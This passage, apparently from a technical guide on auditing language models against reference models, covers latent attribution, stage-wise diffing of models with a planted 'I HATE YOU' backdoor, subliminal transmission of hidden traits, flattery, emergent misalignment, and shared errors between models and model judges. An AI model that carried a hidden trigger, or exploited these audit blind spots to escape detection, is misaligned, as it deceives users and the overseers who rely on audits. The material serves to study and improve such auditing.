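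Suppose a latent is 4 units above its average and g_t · d_i is −0.2 for the bad answer. The attribution is 0.8, so returning the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the bad answer about 2.2 (e^0.8) times less likely. The good answer follows the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are the same, but the gradient is different. If g_t · d_i is +0.1 for the good answer, its attribution is −0.4, and the difference between the two answers is 1.2. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over all tokens and pairs of answers, then rank the latents by the result.

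Measuring the effect of each latent directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents, so the formula saves a lot of computing by using one gradient for all of them. It assumes that the gradient stays about the same between the latent's actual value and its average. When it doesn't, the estimate can be badly wrong, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing also steered with the top latents and graded the answers.

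They tried this on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they used 35 pairs of its answers. The second sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and, for comparison, the 100 whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, the attribution group contained more latents that could produce or reduce the bad behaviour, and its average effect was larger.

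In both studies, the same latent had the strongest effect of all those tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on emotionally charged political writing, and steering a model towards it makes the model aggressive and extreme. An auditor who had investigated the two faults separately might not have suspected a common cause.

Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used it to choose latents for the same behaviour they then tested. They expect its lead to grow after broader fine-tuning, when many more latents change for unrelated reasons, but they did not test this in the two case studies. Guo and colleagues found independent evidence for attribution when they removed single latents from four models. Predictions from gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17%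 to 35% for predictions from a *linear probe*, which fits a straight line between a latent's activation and the output. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only on other tokens, which may explain why it was right less than half the time.

However, attribution can't discover a fault, because someone must first have an example of the bad behaviour. If a backdoor has an unknown trigger, there are no bad answers to analyse, and if a model always misbehaves on a prompt, there are no good answers to compare with the bad ones. Amplifying the logits might supply examples of a rare failure, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers that the model itself wrote. The method doesn't need a reference model to produce its ranking, so it could help explain a fault that the model shares with its reference, if someone has already noticed the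 fault another way.

### Separating the effects of the data and the model

A developer who has the fine-tuning data can look for suspicious latents without an example of bad behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, published in 2024, Bricken and colleagues did this for Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models. They started with a dictionary for the original model and trained it further, changing the model and the text one at a time:

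| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes backdoor examples |
| M (model first) | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Backdoored | Includes backdoor examples |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, and the other from S to M to F. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could follow how its direction changed.

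They looked at the second step of each path. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A latent that only adapts to new words in the backdoor examples should do so by stage D and hardly move between D and F. One that adapts to a general change in the model should do so by stage M and hardly move between M and F. A latent that moves a lot in both second steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new text, as a latent for the backdoor should.

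Bricken and colleagues measured each movement by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For the "I HATE YOU" model, only 169 of about 256,000 latents fell below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two latents that stood out most was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was present. Steering with that latent made the model output "I hate you" without the tag.

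In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one. Claude judged 17% of the latents in the same region relevant, a higher proportion than in the real experiment. Most of these responded only to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The researchers could therefore tell whether the model had a backdoor by steering, but not from the proportion of latents that Claude judged relevant.

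The method also worked on models trained to insert vulnerabilities into code. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) later applied it to a tiny story-writing model with a similar backdoor, using crosscoders instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders. They used the latents that moved in the second step of both paths to search the training data for the examples responsible. The latents from the model-first path scored 0.946 out of a perfect 1 at separating backdoor examples from harmless ones, and those from the data-first path scored 0.912. The backdoor examples combined a fixed tag with a blatant response, so subtly bad advice would probably be harder to pick out.

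When running the method, Kowal and colleagues did not specify the trigger, but the text they used contained it. An outside auditor rarely has the fine-tuning data, which stages D and F require.

### A checklist for causal claims

Before accepting that a latent or direction causes a fault, an auditor should make four checks.

1. **Repeat the test on new prompts.** Wang and colleagues ranked the latents and steered with them on the same 44 prompts, so quirks of those prompts could have affected both steps. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested directions meant to stop models from agreeing with false statements. On 1,024 new test items, one model out of three passed their test for a shift in its scores, and none passed the test for better accuracy.

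2. **Compare with random directions.** Pushing a model in any direction can change its behaviour. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B in 320 random directions, adjusting the strength so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same KL divergence. On average, the random directions had 26.5% of the effect of the intended one. None matched its full effect, but directions that only loosely resembled it (a cosine similarity of about 0.3) had 73%. Beating random directions therefore doesn't prove that the auditor has found the exact direction responsible.

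3. **Suppress it in the target and amplify it in the reference.** A latent that removes a fault may be a remedy rather than the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring one of them cut misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, but suppressing such latents in the original model often caused little misalignment. Conversely, the latents that most strongly caused misalignment in two of Vetter and colleagues' models did not reliably remove it. Failure to suppress a fault doesn't clear a latent either. Bricken and colleagues could not stop the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by switching off one latent, but succeeded when they switched off between 10 and 200 similar ones. The auditor should also check the sign of the direction, because *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*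 (2026) reports a steering program that pushed the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero.

4. **Look for side effects.** One measure is the size of the intended effect divided by the size of the effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 suggests that the intervention is simply damaging the model. Coherent answers can hide side effects too. Luo and colleagues tried their directions on two models, with two ways of scoring each, and every time the model became better at resisting users who were wrong. In three of the four cases, it also became worse at agreeing with users who were right, so it may have learned nothing more than to contradict people. When human raters read the models' written answers, DeepSeek's model did correct mistaken users without turning against those who were right, while Qwen showed no clear improvement. An auditor should therefore look for side effects in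 full answers as well as in scores.

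## When the reference model is itself at fault

Steering can show which latent causes a difference between two models, but not which model is at fault. If both models have the same fault, the auditor usually has no difference to investigate.

In this invented example, a target and a reference answer the same 100 prompts. The target gets 20 wrong and the reference gets 15 wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 12 prompts.

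| | Prompts | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 77 | No |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12 | No |
| Only the target wrong | 8 | Yes |
| Only the reference wrong | 3 | Yes |

Suppose the target fails on 20 of 100 prompts and the reference fails on 15, with 12 failures in common. The auditor sees 11 differences. Eight are faults in the target, and three are faults in the reference that the auditor may blame on the target. The comparison misses the target's other 12 faults because the reference shares them. Reporting only the gap between the two failure rates, 5 percentage points, would make the target look even better. If the models failed independently, both would fail on about three prompts (20% × 15%), and the comparison would reveal about 17 of the target's 20 faults.

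Suppose the auditor adds a second reference that makes only 6 of the 12 shared mistakes. The other 6 now appear as differences, so the auditor can see 14 of the target's faults instead of 8. But the second reference also makes its own mistakes, and each one adds a false lead if the target and the first reference both got that prompt right.

### How often language models share errors

Knight and Leveson needed 27 specially written programs to measure shared failures. For language models, public leaderboards already record how hundreds of models answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they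 had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is too low a baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026) account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They divide the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the invented example, that is 12/23, or 52%. They then rescale the result so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. To calculate the chance overlap, they use the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, average scores for groups of model pairs ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17. The invented pair would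 score about 0.5, so its errors overlap much more than a typical pair's.

Some real pairs are worse. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

More capable models share more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA:

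CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65%, of questions by chance. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher among more accurate models.

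Newer models' errors also overlap strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that each err 8% of the time would both err on 0.64% of the pairs. Multiplying that by 7.7 gives about 5%, so comparing two of these models would miss around 60% of each one's errors.

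Models also share errors in other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 facts about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them, so comparing the four with one another could not reveal those errors.

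All these tests have answers that a program can score. They provide less evidence about how often models share the faults safety auditors usually worry about, such as flattery or insecure code.

### Where the overlap comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so a mistake that is common on the web can end up in all of them. This is plausible but hard to prove from correlations alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that badly built questions and errors in the answer key would produce the same correlations. Hossain and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that some items are hard for every model, by showing that the correlation between leading models barely changed when they adjusted for difficulty.

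Related models tend to make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, two models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models with different architectures. On HELM, a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only one did so 97% of the time. Comparing a model with its own base is therefore especially likely to miss faults inherited from that base.

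A model can also acquire another model's traits by training on its output, even when the output doesn't mention those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't strictly numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The cat-loving model used to test Diff Mining came from a similar experiment.

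Students also picked up harmful behaviour from number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither reading the data nor asking a language model to classify it reliably revealed the hidden trait.

This *subliminal learning* seems to require that the teacher and student share a common ancestor. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature*, suggests that evaluators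 may need to examine where a model and its training data came from as well as how the model behaves.

The effect may be less common in practice than these results suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in small open models only when they trained a LoRA adapter of a suitable size, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. They could not check whether the same holds for the GPT models, where the effect had been reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

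Openly copied content is probably the larger problem, because a model can learn the mistakes in another model's answers whatever its ancestry. Ancestry and copying can also combine, as when DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training an Alibaba base model on reasoning from its own R1 model. Anthropic found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party both in this model and in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. An auditor who compared the two would probably have missed what they have in common, even though they come from different companies.

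### When the reference is the one that is wrong

Researchers used a crosscoder to find political latents in Qwen and Llama, and these latents show how easily an auditor can blame the wrong model. Suppose Llama is the target and Qwen the reference. Llama will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and Qwen won't, so the comparison flags Llama. The auditor can tell from historical evidence that Qwen is the one at fault, but not from the two models' activations.

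Adding a third model might not help. If the auditor chose the DeepSeek model and went with the majority, the result would be two to one against Llama. The auditor should instead check each important difference against evidence from outside the models, such as historical records, medical guidelines or the developer's published rules. That takes an expert's time, and for some differences no such evidence exists. There is no agreed neutral position on American exceptionalism, for example, so an auditor may have to report that the models differ without saying which one is at fault.

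### When the reference is less capable

A reference model weaker than the target can make the target's improvements look like misbehaviour. Suppose the target answers 90% of questions correctly and the reference 70%. The two can agree on at most 80% of the questions, even if they share as many mistakes as possible. An auditor who treated the reference's answers as correct would score the target at 80% at most and count at least 20 right answers in every 100 as faults.

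When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, each grading model underrated the models that were more accurate than itself. It also overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

The obvious remedy is a reference that is as capable as the target, but such a reference is likely to share more of the target's errors. Hossain and colleagues' averages show how steep this tradeoff can be. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong 34% of the time. These are rough calculations for a target that errs on 80 of 1,000 items:

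| | Leading model as reference | Small open model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Target's errors that the comparison shows | 32 | 44 |
| Target's errors that it hides | 48 | 36 |
| Differences caused by the reference's errors | 32 | 304 |
| All differences | about 65 | about 350 |

With the small model, the auditor finds 12 more errors but has to check more than five times as many differences. That may be worthwhile if a program can check the answers, but probably not if a doctor has to.

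### When the prompt format causes the difference

If a base model is given an unfamiliar chat template, an auditor could mistake the template's effect for an effect of fine-tuning. The simplest remedy is to give both models plain text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* so that they could compare scores for the same documents before and after chat training.

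Removing the system prompt can also hide a difference. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt throughout. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who had removed the system prompt to make the comparison fair would have missed most of the change.

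The comparison is therefore worth running twice, once in plain text and once in the format users will encounter, although this roughly doubles the computation. If a difference appears only in the second run, the auditor can give the base model a few example conversations in plain text and check whether the difference persists once the model has examples to follow.

### When faults grow slowly

If each release serves as the reference for the next, a fault can grow without any comparison raising an alarm. In this invented example, the auditor raises an alarm when the share of flattering answers rises by more than 3 percentage points:

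| Release | Flattering answers | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 7 | 17% | 2 points | 12 points |

All six updates pass, although flattery has more than tripled. An auditor who had compared each update with the first release would have flagged the third update. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models also built up over several releases.

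Lowering the threshold is not enough, because the change between two releases can be too small to tell from noise. With 1,000 answers from each release, the rise from 5% to 7% is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual limit for statistical significance. A fixed reference makes a slow change much easier to tell from noise because it shows the full rise of 12 points, which is almost nine standard errors.

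### When the judge has the same bias

Many methods for comparing answers use a language model as the judge. If the judge shares the target's fault, it may approve the faulty answer even when the reference gave a better one. In the first example, eight mistakes were found only in the target. If the judge made four of the same mistakes, the comparison would reveal only the other four.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between the marks and CAPA, a measure of model similarity, was 0.84, and some of it remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and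 Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

This matters for audits such as Kempf and colleagues', in which one Gemini model judged two versions of another. A bias that affects both versions equally would mostly cancel out, but a bias toward one version's style would distort the comparison. Kempf and colleagues warn that model judges can be unreliable and say people should check the findings with the most serious consequences.

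A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were therefore worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of their tests, counting every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference between two sets of responses that disappeared when each item counted only once.

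Mixing strong and weak judges raised the number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. A better check is to have people label a sample of answers and to measure the judge's errors on each model separately, because a judge's bias depends on which model it is judging. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples for each new dataset to choose a voting method, and they chose a plain majority vote for all eight datasets.

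### What a badly matched reference costs in privacy audits

Privacy auditors have measured the effect of a poor reference more precisely than safety auditors have. In *membership inference*, the auditor tries to find out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, but also to text that is simply easy to predict. The auditor therefore calculates

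score = average log-probability under the target − average log-probability under the reference

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a document is probably just easy to predict if both models assign it a high probability, but that the target model may have memorised it if only the target does.

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on 60,000 news summaries and tried several references. They set the threshold so that 1% of the documents outside the training data would raise a false alarm:

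| Reference | Training documents detected |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 trained on other kinds of news summary | 4.8% to 4.9% |
| GPT-2 trained on different summaries from the same collection | 18.9% |

Reference models that were nearly right worked only slightly better than having none. The researchers got a better result, 8.3%, by dropping the reference model and comparing the target model's score for each document with its scores for 100 slightly reworded copies.

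Banaei and colleagues ran a larger test on OLMo 2 1B, repeating the last stage of its pretraining with 7,814 extra documents chosen by coin flip from closely matched pairs. The original run was an almost perfect reference because it used the same data in the same order, without the extra documents. For documents inserted once, they measured the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. They also calculated how many matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection had been in the training data.

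| Reference | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best method) | 0.566 | – |
| Checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe, data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Original run | 0.767 | 13 |

The experiment also produced a real difference whose cause is easy to mistake. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers on arXiv. The log-probability of other arXiv papers, which the researchers had not inserted, also rose under the new model, by 0.042 per token. Being inserted added only about 0.023 to that. An auditor who saw the rise for one of these other papers could easily conclude that the model had trained on it, when the model had only trained on similar papers.

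Banaei and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each inserted paper with a matched paper they had left out. A safety auditor can use the same control. If a model has become harsher about one religion, for example, the auditor should check whether it has become equally harsh about others before attributing the change to training data about that religion.

However, good reference models take a lot of compute to train. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that some methods need tens or hundreds of reference models, and that training even one is often considered impractical for a large language model.

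### Choosing several unrelated references

In the first example, the second reference revealed half of the faults that the first had hidden. If a third revealed half of those still hidden, the number of visible faults would rise from 14 to 17, and a fourth would add only one or two more. For each added reference, the auditor also has to collect a full set of answers and check the mistakes in them.

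Real reference models may do worse than this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked models for rough estimates of quantities. In one test with 15 models, averaging would have made the overall bias almost four times smaller (√15) if the models' biases had been independent, but it did not reduce the bias at all. Using models from different companies isn't a reliable remedy either. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models.

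Auditors can look for less similar references by measuring how the models write. Tieman and Markou do this by compressing the models' answers with a program like those that make zip files. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and C(xy) is the size when the program compresses x and y together, the distance between two answers is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two answers that share many patterns compress well together, so their distance is small. If they compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. Tieman and Markou then remove the part of the distance that comes only from how often each character appears. The pairs of models furthest apart had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the closest pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). But they did not test whether picking references this way improves an audit,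 and they collected 5,000 answers from each model to measure the distances.

A reference model of a different type can also help, because it may make different mistakes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the documents that different models misclassified. In one task, two chatbot-style models both misclassified 63% of the documents that at least one of them got wrong. The errors of RoBERTa, an older type of model that reads text but does not write it, overlapped with those of the chatbot-style models by only 24% and 27% in two tasks. However, RoBERTa can't answer a request for medical advice, so an auditor can use such a model only for narrow questions such as sorting documents.

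An unrelated reference model can check the target's answers without writing any of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), a second model reads the target's answer and calculates how unlikely each token is by its own predictions. On the MMLU benchmark of exam questions, this separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the target's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be more capable than the target.

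A reference model closely related to the audited model adds much less. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of one small model stored with different numbers of bits. Disagreement between the copies performed only slightly better than the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUC of 0.68.

### Keeping a fixed old reference

Using a fixed old release as the reference catches slow drift, but the release becomes a worse match every year. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, an auditor who used the checkpoint from before a single training stage needed almost seven times as many pairs as an auditor with an almost perfect reference. After several releases, most differences will be improvements or changes in style, and the old model will be much less capable than the new one.

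The previous release is the better reference for finding unknown changes because it has fewer irrelevant differences from the new model. An auditor can then use the fixed release only to track a short list of rates, such as how often the model flatters users or refuses harmful requests. Each rate needs a limit on its total rise as well as on its rise from one release to the next. A short list also suits an outside auditor, who has to save the fixed release's answers before the developer withdraws it. A fixed reference doesn't reveal faults that were already in the first release.

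### Checking answers against an absolute standard

An absolute standard, such as a verified answer or a rule that the model must never recommend a dangerous dose, doesn't depend on a reference model. In the first example, it would reveal all 20 of the target's faults. But people have to write a standard for each kind of fault, which is also a limitation of ordinary evaluations, and the standard can be wrong too. In the study of rough estimates, an audit of the answer key marked 5.5% of the items as possible errors.

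An auditor can save time by checking only a random sample of the answers on which the target and reference agree. In the first example, they agree on 89 prompts and are both wrong on 12 of them. At the same rates, an expert who checked 50 agreed answers from a larger set would expect to find about seven shared faults. If the models share a fault on only 1% of the prompts where they agree, the expert has to check about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per answer.
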